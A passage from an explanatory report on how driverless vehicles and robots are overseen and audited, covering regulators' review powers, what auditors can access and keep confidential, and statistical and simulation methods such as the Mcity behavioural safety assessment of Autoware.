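Until a standard exists, federal oversight of most driverless vehicles happens after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, which received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems from mid-June to the end of 2025. Calculating a crash rate from that count would require knowing how far the vehicles drove. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up of crash reports, including those about driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

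The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include the safety case, safety management systems and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Much of AV STEP's subject matter could return in this guidance, but companies would not have to follow it.

Congress has considered making the safety case compulsory. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill that a subcommittee approved in February 2026, would require companies to prepare one for their driverless vehicles, but not to submit it to NHTSA routinely. A vehicle could therefore drive on public roads before anyone outside the company had read its safety case. NHTSA would have to request the document, and would probably do so mostly after crashes.

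A modest change to the bill would bring it closer to AV STEP. Companies could keep the safety case but send NHTSA an outside assessor's summary, including any restrictions on access. The agency would have less to read, and it would know which safety cases to ask for.

### Who must look in California, Britain and China

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is the outside examiner, and officials review a company's application for a permit to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy vehicles to the public. The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise after the October 2023 crash. To charge passengers, a company needs a further permit from the state's Public Utilities Commission. A driverless taxi that needs no federal approval may therefore still face state review, although a company can start in another state with lighter rules.

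Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it as self-driving. In practice, government agencies will do the technical work. The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives, so the government knows whom to question later. The full system is planned for the second half of 2027.

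China's industry ministry approves vehicle models before sale, and designated testing institutions examine the vehicles. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's mandatory standard for automated driving builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions. A company may be able to reuse much of its European safety case in China, but a Chinese institution would still have to examine the vehicle.

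## What auditors are allowed to see and must keep confidential

Even when an auditor has a duty to examine a robot or driverless car, the company can grant some kinds of access and refuse others. An auditor might interview every engineer but see no driving logs, or test the machine for a week without learning how the company trained it.

### Ten kinds of access

The example in the table is a warehouse robot that stops when a neural network detects a person. Its source code is the instructions programmers wrote. Its training data are the images the network learned from, and its model weights are the numbers the network learned from those images.

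| Access to | Can reveal that | Can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | No rule requires a hazard review before an update | Whether staff follow the rules |
| Safety case | A claim has no evidence behind it | Bad results that the company left out |
| Staff interviews | Engineers skip reviews when a deadline is close | Problems that nobody at the company has noticed |
| Site visits | People walk where the safety case assumes nobody does | Rare events, and anything the site tidied up beforehand |
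| Incident and driving logs | Near misses cluster in one aisle | Events that the robot didn't register |
| Simulator | The robot brakes late when someone steps out from a shelf | Anything the simulator gets wrong, such as a wet floor |
| The machine itself | It stops too slowly | Situations that the auditor didn't try |
| Source code | A programming error can block the stop signal | What the neural network has learned |
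| Training data | Hardly any images show wheelchair users | How well the finished network detects them anyway |
| Model weights | The network misses people in dim light | Faults in the brakes, the camera mount or the building |

Auditors can often learn more by combining different kinds of access than from any one kind alone. For example, a company's policy may require an investigation of every near miss. If auditors can also read the logs and interview engineers, they may find forty near misses in the logs but engineers who remember only twelve investigations, which suggests that the policy isn't being followed.

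### The worker who crouches

In a hypothetical case, a robot's detector misses one standing person in 500 but one crouching person in five. The maker tested it on 10,000 images of people, of whom only 100 were crouching. The detector missed about 20 people in each group, or 0.4% overall, which is below the maker's limit of 0.5%.

An auditor who receives only documents will read, correctly, that the detector finds 99.6% of people. The auditor could ask for the results broken down by posture, but would first have to suspect that posture matters.

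Interviews and a site visit can lead the auditor to suspect that the detector misses crouching people. The auditor watches workers take goods from the bottom shelves and estimates that one in five people in the robot's path is crouching. A technician recalls a robot that rolled up to a man tying his shoelaces. If the estimate is right, the detector would miss about 4% of people in the robot's path, ten times the reported rate, but the auditor cannot calculate this yet.

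An auditor with access to the machine can place a crouching dummy in its path. If the detector misses the dummy as often as it misses a crouching person, 20 trials have a 99% chance of producing at least one miss. An auditor who had not visited the warehouse and used a standing dummy would have had a 96% chance of seeing no misses.

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of the miss rate, so the auditor next asks for the logs and test data. Sorting the test images by posture shows that the detector missed 20 of 100 crouching people, so the true rate is probably between about 13% and 29%. The driving logs don't include the people the robot missed, because it makes an entry only when its detector finds someone. To find them, the auditor needs the raw camera recordings.

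With the source code, training data and weights, the auditor finally finds the cause. The maker had told its image labellers to mark a person only if the whole body was visible. Most crouching people were partly behind a shelf or box, so the labellers left them unmarked and the network learned to treat them as background. The weights also let the auditor run the network on thousands of new images and find that it misses people bending over pallets too.

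The auditor could have found the main fault without seeing any of the maker's most valuable secrets, largely because of an afternoon spent in the warehouse. The deepest access mattered for the repair, because if the auditor hadn't had it, the maker could have added a few hundred images of crouching people to the training data, passed a second test with a dummy and left the labelling rule in place.

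### Grading an audit by its access

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies, each giving auditors more access than the last. They designed the levels for general-purpose AI and excluded driverless cars, so the table's last column is a judgement about how well each level would suit robots.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Use for robots |
|---|---|---|
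| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months, test access to one system, a few internal documents and interviews | Carries over, with a robot in a test hall instead of an online model |
| 2, moderate | Months, the unredacted safety case, incident records, part of the training data, staff from several departments | Carries over best |
| 3, high | Years, the models' weights, any record or process, continuous monitoring | Carries over in part |
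| 4, very high | Permanent checks by several independent teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs | Inspections carry over, but proof that the company hid nothing may not |

At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second level, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the system they examined is the one customers use. For a warehouse robot, they would repeat the stopping tests and compare the software on a few delivered robots with the audited version. In the invented case, a second-level auditor would probably have found the crouching problem.

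Second-level auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption would have been wrong at PIP, where staff hid the industrial silicone before each visit.

At the third level, continuous monitoring suits robots well, because many fleets already send data back to the maker. Searching for secret training runs matters less, since a person detector trained in secret can't injure anyone until the maker installs it in a robot. At the fourth level, auditors would take sample hardware apart to look for tampering, which product-testing laboratories can already do with a robot. But ruling out deception across thousands of robots in customers' buildings may be harder than in a few data centres.

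The scale also leaves out access to the place where the robot works, which a robot audit needs. It grades only access to the company that built the system, and a robot's maker usually can't let an auditor into a customer's building. To check a robot in a customer's warehouse, the auditor needs a second agreement, with the customer.

Price will limit how far robot makers go. The same paper very loosely estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit of an AI company and $1 million or more for a second-level one. If a robot audit cost as much, the first level alone would add $1,500 to $3,000 to the price of each robot for a maker that sells 200 a year. A single person-detection system should be much cheaper to examine than a general-purpose model, though nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for robots.

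### What EU law lets authorities and notified bodies see

The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives national authorities the strongest access rights. An authority that gives reasons can demand all the documents it needs to check a robot's conformity. It can also demand the source code or programming logic of the safety-related software, but only if it can't check conformity without them.

The regulation defines source code as the installed version of the software, written in a programming language that people can understand. A neural network's weights are millions of numbers that people can't read that way, so a maker could argue that the definition excludes them. The authority's general right to information might still cover the weights, but the regulation never mentions them.

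A notified body has less certain rights, and they depend on the procedure the maker picks:

- In type-examination, the body can ask for more than one sample robot, but the technical file has to include source code only if an authority has requested it.
- In full quality assurance, the maker must open the places where it designs, builds, inspects, tests and stores its robots. It must also hand over "all necessary information", including test data and staff qualifications.
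- In unit verification, the file must allow the body to assess the robot, but its list of minimum contents includes neither source code nor a description of the AI's data.

If sensor data control the robot's safety functions, the file for type-examination or full quality assurance must describe, where appropriate, the data and the development and testing methods. An auditor can learn much less from a description than from the data itself. The maker of the hypothetical robot could accurately describe its 10,000 test images without mentioning that only 100 of the people in them were crouching.

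A notified body can refuse a certificate when the evidence doesn't establish that the robot conforms. This power works best when the body already suspects a problem and knows which evidence to ask for.

The AI Act gives auditors more access. Under its Annex VII, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary, remotely if appropriate. It can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's don't satisfy it. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. With these rights, a notified body could have sorted the test images by posture itself.

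Most robots will not be covered by these access rights. When the European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, it moved machinery to a part of the Act where the rights don't apply. It kept them for medical devices, including surgical robots, starting in August 2028. A surgical robot model already on sale by then is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly.

The AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation include duties on training data but not Annex VII's access rights, because the Commission's new power covers the regulation's safety requirements but not its assessment procedures. From 2028, the maker of a warehouse robot may therefore have much the same duties on training data as the maker of a surgical robot, while the warehouse robot's notified body has no matching right to access the data. This difference is hard to justify, since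 the regulation's preamble lists these systems' dependence on data and their opacity among the reasons for requiring an outside assessment.

### Why companies want secrecy

Trade secrets are the most common reason for keeping audit material confidential. Logs and training data show which problems a company has solved and how, and they may have cost many millions to collect. In January 2022, Waymo sued California's DMV to stop it releasing parts of a permit application, including how its cars handle emergencies, and a state judge sided with the company the next month. Such disputes are difficult because the information a company wants to keep secret can also bear on the safety of other road users.

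Security is a better reason to delay disclosing a flaw than to keep it secret permanently. In September 2025, researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that let a nearby attacker take complete control. An auditor who finds such a flaw should keep the details confidential while the maker repairs it. But the researchers said they went public after Unitree stopped answering them, and a flaw that the maker never repairs becomes more dangerous if customers don't know about it.

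Camera logs contain personal data, such as faces, number plates and the length of workers' toilet breaks. Under European data protection law, a company can share these logs with an auditor if it has a legal basis, but it should share no more than the audit requires. For the crouching problem, the auditor could probably work with blurred faces, but blurring whole bodies would destroy the evidence.

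Companies also fear lawsuits. If an auditor warns in a report that a robot endangers crouching workers, and the robot hits one a month later, the worker's lawyer will want that report. Some companies may therefore prefer an auditor who gives bad news by telephone rather than in writing. This reason deserves the least sympathy of the four, because the report hurts the company's case by showing that it knew of a danger and left it in place.

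### How auditors can see secrets without spreading them

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the auditor promises not to reveal what it learns. Its important terms are the exceptions and the list of people the auditor may talk to. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments of AI models are done under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and companies sometimes don't name the assessor. Readers of a published summary can't tell what such a contract stopped the assessor from writing.

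In on-premises review, the auditor reads sensitive material at the company's office, often on the company's computer, and takes no copies away. This protects source code and weights better than a promise of confidentiality does, but it lets the company see which files the auditor opens and infer what the auditor suspects. The same paper recommends test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests. Cryptographic tools could eventually protect both sides, though so far developers have tried the leading example only on small AI systems that weren't in commercial use.

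The paper also borrows the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers. This is a small group that may see the secrets but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm with two competing robot makers as clients could use a separate team for each.

Redacting (blacking out) a supplier's prices or a worker's name before the auditor reads a report usually does no harm, but redacting the cause of an incident does. An auditor who sees only the redacted version can't tell which kind of information is missing. One solution is to let the auditor read the full report on site and take away a redacted copy.

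Legal privilege lets a company withhold some documents from a court. In the United States, it protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Some companies therefore have their law firm hire the investigator, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged for the work, but the court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A routine safety audit would be at least as hard to protect.

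Privilege also covers only the report, not the facts in it, so a lawyer can still ask an engineer under oath whether the detector misses crouching people. A company that shows a privileged report to outsiders may lose the protection, which gives it a reason to keep the report from regulators and customers.

NHTSA has its own confidentiality rules, in 49 CFR Part 512. A company that sends the agency a document marks the parts it considers confidential, explains why, and supplies a second version without them for the public. NHTSA's lawyers decide whether the claim is justified, and the company can ask them to reconsider before anything is released. The agency can still publish confidential information about a safety defect if it decides it would help with a recall. These rules bind NHTSA and don't release an auditor from an NDA.

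### When the auditor finds an imminent danger

Suppose the robot's maker sent the faulty detector to 300 robots in an overnight update. Each robot encounters one crouching person a day, the detector misses one in five of them, and one miss in a hundred ends in a collision. The fleet would have about four collisions a week. An auditor who has signed an NDA discovers the fault the next morning.

The auditor can always tell the maker about the problem, because an NDA doesn't stop the auditor from discussing a client's product with that client. Most makers would withdraw the update that day. The case is harder if this maker replies that the fix will come with next month's release.

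#### Under a private contract

A private auditor who finds that a robot is dangerous usually has to tell only the client. Most NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, but the law rarely requires a private auditor to report the danger. Engineers are a partial exception, because the code of the main US society for licensed engineers requires members to notify an appropriate authority if a client overrules them and lives are at risk. However, many people who work on robots have no such licence.

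It is less clear whether the auditor *may* tell anyone else. American trade secret law protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to a government official. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, including a contractor's staff, who report a breach of product safety law that they learned of through their work, and an NDA can't remove that protection. It also protects them if they go public with good reason to believe that the breach puts the public in imminent danger.

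Both laws apply only to a suspected breach of the law, so a danger alone isn't enough. That is a serious gap in the United States, where no federal standard specifies how well a warehouse robot must detect people. Courts are reluctant to enforce a contract that hides a serious danger from the authorities, but an auditor wouldn't know whether a particular court would enforce it until after the maker had sued.

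Calling the warehouses would protect the workers fastest, but it is the riskiest choice legally, because the American protection doesn't cover disclosures to customers. Saying nothing is also risky, since an injured worker could sue the auditor for negligence.

#### Under accreditation rules

An accredited certifier has a clearer procedure but hardly more freedom to disclose what it finds. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an audit leader who finds signs of an immediate and significant risk must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certifier. The certifier can stop the audit or suspend the certificate. Anyone who asks can find out whether a certificate is still valid, so a warehouse that checked would learn of a suspension, but probably not the reason for it.

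The standard lets the certifier reveal confidential information if the client agrees or the law requires it. It doesn't require the certifier to warn a regulator or the people working next to the robots.

#### As a notified body

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a notified body's staff owe the maker professional secrecy, except towards the competent authorities of the country where they do the work. A notified body working in Germany could therefore warn the German authorities immediately. The exception is less clear for authorities in other countries, and the German authorities would have to pass the warning on to them.

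The regulation doesn't plainly oblige the body to make that call. If the robot fails the requirements, the body must demand corrections and refuse the certificate. If it has already approved the maker's quality system, it must suspend or withdraw the approval where necessary. It must report any refusal, suspension or withdrawal to the authority that supervises notified bodies, and tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the maker to get approval from one of them. But a different authority, the market surveillance authority, orders recalls, and nothing guarantees the report will reach it quickly.

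The maker has the clearest duty to report. If it has reason to believe that a robot on the market breaks the rules and endangers people, it must immediately inform the authorities of every member state where it sold the robot. A written warning from any auditor gives it that reason, so waiting for next month's release would probably be illegal. The warning is therefore useful even if the auditor can't show it to anyone else, because the maker can no longer say it didn't know.

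A better contract would settle most of this in advance. It could let the auditor inform a named authority and the robots' operators if the auditor believes that someone may soon be seriously hurt and the maker hasn't acted within, say, 24 hours. The auditor would disclose only the facts needed to keep people safe, which here are the software version and the advice to switch the robots off. A false alarm would be expensive because 300 robots would stand idle, but the maker would have a day to answer the concern before the auditor disclosed it. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

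### The companies' case for narrow access

Companies have reasonable arguments for showing auditors less. The same few specialists audit competing firms and sometimes go to work for them. Waymo accused a former engineer of taking some 14,000 files before he joined Uber, and Uber settled the dispute in 2018 with shares then worth about $245 million. No penalty can restore a trade secret after a competitor has seen it. Every extra copy of the source code or model weights also gives attackers another target.

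Much of what an auditor could ask for has little to do with safety, and providing it takes engineers' time. The European Union accepts part of this argument in the preamble to its Machinery Regulation, which calls for detailed plans of a machine's sub-assemblies only where an assessor can't judge conformity without them. A maker may also be unable to show code that belongs to a supplier. Where audits are voluntary, a company may well refuse one if it would have to open everything to the auditor.

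The crouching example supports the companies up to a point, since the auditor found the fault before seeing the code or the weights. An auditor's access should therefore depend on the claim being checked. An auditor needs a robot and a test hall to check a claim about stopping distance. Checking that the detector works for everyone in the warehouse requires test data broken down by posture, and probably the raw recordings too.

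Whatever the reasons for limiting an auditor's access, the audit report should at least list what the auditor asked for and didn't get, as NHTSA's withdrawn AV STEP proposal would have required. Such a list gives away very little. For example, "The company declined to provide camera recordings from March to May" reveals nothing about how the detector works, but a buyer who reads it knows what to ask next.

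Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence on something important must qualify their opinion, and if the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they must decline to give one. An auditor examining a robot could likewise approve its brakes but state that they have no opinion on whether it can detect crouching people.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors treat an unjustified refusal to share information as a bad sign, known as an adverse inference. That seems fair when a company withholds its own incident reports, but unfair when a supplier's contract prevents the company from sharing code. They recommend a fair process for settling such disputes, and an auditor could also ask the supplier directly.

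A list of refusals can't include records the auditor never knew existed. The auditor can reduce this problem by asking for an index first and choosing records from it. If a company numbers its incident reports from 1 to 412 and hands over 380, the auditor knows to ask about the other 32. But an incident that nobody reported leaves no gap in the numbers, so the auditor will hear about it only from someone who was there.

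## Testing a vehicle's behaviour without access to its software

An outside tester can learn a good deal about a driverless car by watching how it drives, even without its logs, code or training data. The simplest test is to let the car drive in ordinary traffic and count its crashes. This takes a very long time, because even human drivers rarely crash.

### How many crash-free miles are enough

If a car has driven *n* miles without a crash, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. A car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting that far. Human drivers in Michigan average roughly 3 crashes per million miles, so showing that a driverless car crashes no more often than they do takes about one million crash-free miles.

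Driving a million miles without a crash is a hard test to pass. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would average three crashes over that distance and have only a 5% chance of having none. A car ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. If the car has one crash, the tester can continue, but the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the car needs almost 1.6 million miles in total to pass.

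The number of crash-free test miles required also depends on which crashes count. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, puts the American rate at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 with an estimate of unreported ones. Showing that a vehicle meets the first rate takes about 1.6 million crash-free miles, while the second takes about 0.8 million.

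Deaths are much rarer. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, so a car would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock reached nearly the same distance from 2013 figures, and calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

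Driverless fleets are now large enough to allow some comparison with human death rates. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. At the national death rate, human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance. But Waymo changed its software many times during those miles. The national rate also includes country roads, while analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's data come only from urban roads mapped in advance.

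The evidence on ordinary crashes is stronger. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 64 crashes instead of 203, and the difference is far too large to be luck. But 50 million miles is too few to tell much about deaths, because human drivers would average about half a death over that distance. The study was also possible only after the public had shared the road with the cars for years.

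### Making rare dangers common

Simulation lets a tester look for crashes before anyone is at risk, but realistic simulated traffic has the same problem as real traffic, since nearly all of it is uneventful. Importance sampling gets around this by making dangerous events common in the simulator and then giving each one less weight in the result. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, a 2016 paper, applied it to cars changing lanes. The estimate is:

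*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ *W*(*xᵢ*) × *c*(*xᵢ*), where *W*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips and *xᵢ* is the traffic on trip *i*. The term *c* is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *W* is the probability of that traffic on real roads, *P*, divided by its probability in the simulator, *q*.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one real trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in one in five of these cases. Its true crash rate is one per 50,000 trips. A plain simulation of 1,000 trips would probably contain no dangerous cut-ins, so the tester makes one happen on half of the trips. The car crashes about 100 times. The tester weights each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by the simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Adding the weights gives 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives 0.00002, which is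 one in 50,000. Plain simulation would need more than five million trips to be as precise.

The method is much weaker against dangers that the tester didn't think of. If the car also has an unsuspected fault that makes it crash on one ordinary trip in 20,000, its true rate is 7 crashes per 100,000 trips. But the simulation includes only 500 ordinary trips, so it has a 97.5% chance of missing the fault and reporting about 2 per 100,000. If the fault does cause a crash in the simulation, that single crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 200 per 100,000. The average over many simulations would be correct, but a tester may run only one.

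Real traffic also has far more variables than this example. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) called the choice of a good *q* for complex situations an open problem. If the simulator can't produce a certain kind of traffic, no weighting will show how the car handles it.

### Fourteen driving skills

Researchers at the University of Michigan's Mcity track have built an assessment that uses both staged situations and importance sampling. It needs no documents from the vehicle's maker, whereas confirmatory tests under UN Regulation No. 185 check a vehicle against its maker's safety case. Mcity had demonstrated an earlier track-test protocol in June 2021 and started testing a driverless shuttle for Detroit in 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023). Liu, Wang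 and colleagues set out the current method in October 2026 in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, and reported the results in *Part II* (2026).

The researchers assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They chose it because it was accessible, and they accept that it may not drive as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

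The first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for people. It tests 14 skills, chosen to cover the types of crash that made up 63.3% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. For each skill, the researchers vary a few conditions to create test cases. For a car cutting in, they vary the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds, using realistic values from 11,701 cut-ins in a public dataset of recorded traffic.

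The researchers grade each case by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision. If another car cuts in while travelling 6 metres per second more slowly, the required deceleration is the square of that speed difference divided by twice the gap. A 12-metre gap requires 1.5 metres per second squared, which counts as low risk. A 5-metre gap requires 3.6, a medium risk, and a 3-metre gap requires 6, a high risk. A 2-metre gap would require 9, but the researchers put maximum braking on a dry road at about 7, so they exclude that case as impossible. They also exclude trivial cases, and they space the test cases more closely where the risk is higher.

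The full test has 783 cases, and the car attempts each one three times in simulation. If it collides in any attempt, it fails the skill being tested. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table compares these results with those in an earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

| Skill | Cases in 2026 | Attempts ending in a collision | 2026 result | 2025 result |
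|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming car drifting over | 51 | 71% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a car turning left | 99 | 56% | Fail | Fail |
| Turn left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a car turning right | 72 | 3% | Fail | Fail |
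| Turn right | 37 | 32% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Join a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail | Pass |
| Respond to a car joining a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail | Fail |
| Pass a stopped car that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass | Pass |
| Obey a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass | Pass |

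The total was also six in 2025, but four of the individual results changed. For some skills, the collision rate changed a lot while the result stayed the same. When another car turned right in front of Autoware, Autoware hit it in 39 of 72 cases in 2025 and in at most 6 of 72 in 2026. New test cases, different settings or different software could each explain such changes. A buyer should therefore ask for the collision rates too, because a total of "6 out of 14" doesn't show most of these changes.

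The test also rates how cautiously the car drove when it avoided a collision. For example, after a pedestrian leaves its path, a car that enters that space within one second is rated aggressive, and one that waits five seconds or more is rated ultra-conservative. The car's category is its least cautious rating on any measure. Autoware overreacted to a car cutting in on 81% of attempts, and needlessly hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Some boundaries between categories come from traffic research, while others are the researchers' own engineering judgements.

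Liu and colleagues say that a pass certifies a skill at a stated confidence level, which they set at 95%. This confidence differs from that in the crash-free-miles calculation because it assumes that a car that passes one case will probably also pass similar ones. The riskier the case, the narrower the range of cases that count as similar. In the cut-in test, the researchers set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. If they had drawn the 36 cut-in cases at random, passing them all would show only that the car fails fewer than about 8% of such cases. Their assumption is reasonable for braking, which usually gets easier as the gap grows, but neural networks can fail one case and pass similar ones.

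### Laps in dangerous traffic

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated Mcity, which has traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. Other cars start in different places and behave differently on every lap.

Standard models of human driving almost never produce a crash, so the researchers added human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice a nearby car for a while. The researchers adjusted how often these errors happened until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. Simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor.

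Importance sampling then makes this traffic more dangerous. At each moment, the simulator identifies the car most likely to cause a collision and raises the probability of its dangerous manoeuvres by a factor of up to 3,000, while all the others drive normally. For example, if a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light, the simulator could raise that chance to 3 in 100 and give any resulting crash a weight of 1/3,000. Over a whole lap, it multiplies the weights from every moment.

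The simulator predicts which manoeuvres are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. This lets the researchers treat the car as a black box, but the simulator therefore concentrates on situations that would trouble a person and gives no extra emphasis to those that would confuse only the software. The researchers say the way they set this emphasis reduces the effect of errors in the predictions.

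After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Importance sampling was hardly necessary for a system that crashes this often, because plain simulation would produce 96 crashes, enough for an estimate within 20%, in about 32,000 miles. The same precision for a car as good as a human driver would take about 32 million miles. Importance sampling is most useful for vehicles that rarely crash, so a result for a commercial driverless taxi would be a much better demonstration.

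The laps also revealed faults that the researchers hadn't looked for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a car pass, even though that car had a red light. The software didn't account for traffic lights when predicting other cars' movements, a limitation listed in its manual. Without the manual, a tester could have recorded the stop but would have had to guess the cause.

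In the 2025 version of the study, the researchers calculated the crash rate without the laps on which the car got stuck. A car that often freezes in roundabouts could therefore have a low crash rate, so a buyer should also ask for the number of excluded laps.

### A Tesla and a Lincoln on the track

The researchers also tried both tests with real cars at Mcity, to show that this was possible rather than to assess the cars fully. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving took part of the competency test. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, five for each skill.

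Five successes are weak evidence. If the researchers had picked the cases at random, a car that fails 45% of them would still have a 5% chance of passing all five. But the test needed nothing from Tesla. The only equipment the researchers attached to the car was a satellite positioning receiver, which they used to time the platforms' movements. Anyone with a track could run the same test on a car from a dealer, but not on driverless taxis that aren't for sale.

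For the second test, a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove around the real track among virtual cars. This let the researchers stage collisions without damaging anything. In one, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The Lincoln had the right of way, but the researchers thought it could have reacted earlier. They observed several kinds of crash on the track but did not calculate a crash rate from them.

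In both the simulated laps and the Lincoln test, the researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of the other cars rather than having it detect them with its cameras and laser scanners. The crash rate therefore measures Autoware's decisions and excludes any failure to detect other cars. Supplying the positions also required a connection into the software. A company could provide a sealed working copy without revealing its code, but it would have to cooperate. Liu and colleagues suggest adding simulated sensor data, which will be essential for testing end-to-end systems.

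### When the simulated traffic is wrong

The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the accuracy of the traffic model behind it. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, the true number of crashes caused by red-light running would be about twice the estimate. An error of that size hardly matters for a system that crashes 1,000 times as often as people, but it could determine whether a good driverless car looks safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

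The close match with Michigan's crash rate is limited evidence that the model is accurate, because the researchers had adjusted it using Michigan crash data from the same years. Predicting crashes in a city whose data they hadn't used would be a stronger test. They also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density, speeds and waiting times at lights. And people may drive differently around a driverless car, perhaps cutting in more often because they expect it to brake.

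The researchers say that simulating people and sensors realistically is one of the method's biggest challenges. They hope that AI models trained to predict how a scene will develop can help, but say that such tests need more work before they are reliable.

### Practising for the test

A company that knows the test can prepare for it. The researchers change the traffic at random on every lap, which is a good defence against a car memorising the right responses. But their traffic simulator is open source, so a company could train its car in it for millions of laps. Some of what the car learned would be useful on real roads, but it might also learn habits that work only with simulated drivers, who make a limited set of mistakes.

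The competency test is easier to prepare for, because the papers list the 14 skills and the range of conditions for each. A tester could keep the exact cases secret, add a few unannounced skills and repeat some of the simulated cases on a track.

### One town, one speed limit, one version

The assessment covers daytime driving in dry weather on urban streets with a 30 mph limit, so it provides no evidence about driving in snow, in darkness or on motorways. The researchers don't claim that their 14 skills fully cover even city driving, and they tested compliance with only one traffic law, stopping at red lights. They say other testers can add skills and adapt the method to other places. Each new place would need its own traffic and crash data, which may be hard to find outside well-studied cities.

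The papers set no rule for how long a result stays valid after the software changes. The repair to the roundabout fault had already made the tested version of Autoware slightly out of date. A sensible rule would be to rerun all 783 simulated cases after every update and repeat the laps after major ones. The laps took about 936 hours on several rented servers, so a tester would need more servers to keep up with weekly updates. Track tests are slower, so testers would have to reserve them for the most important changes.

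### Mobile robots and humanoids

Outside testers usually measure one property of a robot's behaviour at a time, such as contact force or stopping time. It is unclear whether any outside body has estimated how often a mobile robot or humanoid would injure people in realistic surroundings, as Mcity did for vehicle crashes.

A competency test for warehouse robots would be fairly easy to build. A tester could send dummies out from behind shelves at different speeds and distances, some standing and some crouching, and grade each case by how hard the robot has to brake. If the robot touched no dummies in 300 randomly chosen encounters, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it touches people in fewer than 1% of them. Even so, a robot that meets 50 people a day could touch someone about every two days, so the buyer would need a much longer test or other evidence.

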